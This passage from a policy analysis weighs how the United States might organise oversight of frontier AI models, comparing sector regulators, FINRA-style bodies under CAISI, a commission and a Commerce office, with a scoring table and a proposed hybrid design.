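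Regulating AI sector by sector leaves a gap because no regulator covers the general model underneath each product. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a school all use Alder's chatbot, which can also guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. The FDA might test the hospital's diagnostic tool, and a banking regulator might check the bank's loans for discrimination. Neither would have a reason to ask about pathogens, and nobody would inspect the model before Alder released it.

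Cato would fill the gap with several small versions of FINRA. One for cyber risks might answer to the cybersecurity agency CISA, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. Private evaluators could compete to find better tests, while a federal agency would decide on penalties and whether to block releases. CAISI would decide which models need testing and set a minimum standard for all the bodies.

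The plan would use agencies' existing knowledge, but it has several weaknesses. CISA mostly gives advice and has little experience of telling software companies what they may sell. No existing agency specialises in AI systems that escape their developers' control. A single model could need approval from several bodies, and each might assume that another had checked a danger that falls between their remits. Cato itself warns that companies would look for the most lenient supervisor. CAISI's minimum standard would help, but writing and defending it would require much of the staff that a single regulator would need.

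### Comparing the four forms

The scores below are rough judgments, from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong), and assume that Congress passes a competent law in each case.

| | New commission | Office in Commerce | Supervised industry body | Existing agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of new rules | 2: full procedure and a majority vote | 3: full procedure, but one official decides | 4: routine changes can start on filing | 2: several agencies must act separately |
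| Expertise in frontier models | 3: Congress could allow higher pay, but few staff exist to inherit | 3: CAISI's testers already work there | 4: industry salaries and engineers on loan | 2: staff know hospitals and banks better than models |
| Resistance to industry | 3: no duty to promote business, but only one industry to oversee | 2: the department promotes business | 2: a few developers vote and supply staff | 3: most also regulate many other companies |
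| Resistance to political direction | 2: the president can fire members, but dissenters can publish | 1: the secretary serves the president | 3: a private board, but a removable supervisor | 2: the president would have to direct several agencies |
| Time to set up | 2: needs a law, nominees and offices | 4: needs a law, but has some staff | 2: needs a law, a board and a rulebook | 5: can start under existing law |

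The industry body has the highest total, 15 out of 25, but the total weights every quality equally. Resistance to industry probably matters most for a regulator that judges confidential evidence about catastrophic risks, and the industry body is among the weakest on that quality. Existing agencies come second with 14, mainly because they could start at once. However, their job would be smaller, since none of them would inspect the general model.

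Congress could combine a federal office with a private technical body. The office would set the limits, run the most dangerous tests and make every binding decision. The private body, with an independent majority, would draft and update the more routine tests, and the office could change any of them. Existing agencies would keep control of AI in their own fields and receive the office's findings about the underlying model. This arrangement would keep most of an industry body's speed for the tests that go out of date fastest, and it fits what the courts have allowed so far.

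The Commerce Department is the practical place to start because CAISI is there. Congress moved radio and aviation regulation out of that department once it had seen the problems, and it could do the same with AI. The move would be much easier if the first law gave the office its own budget, staff and powers, so that Congress could transfer them together.
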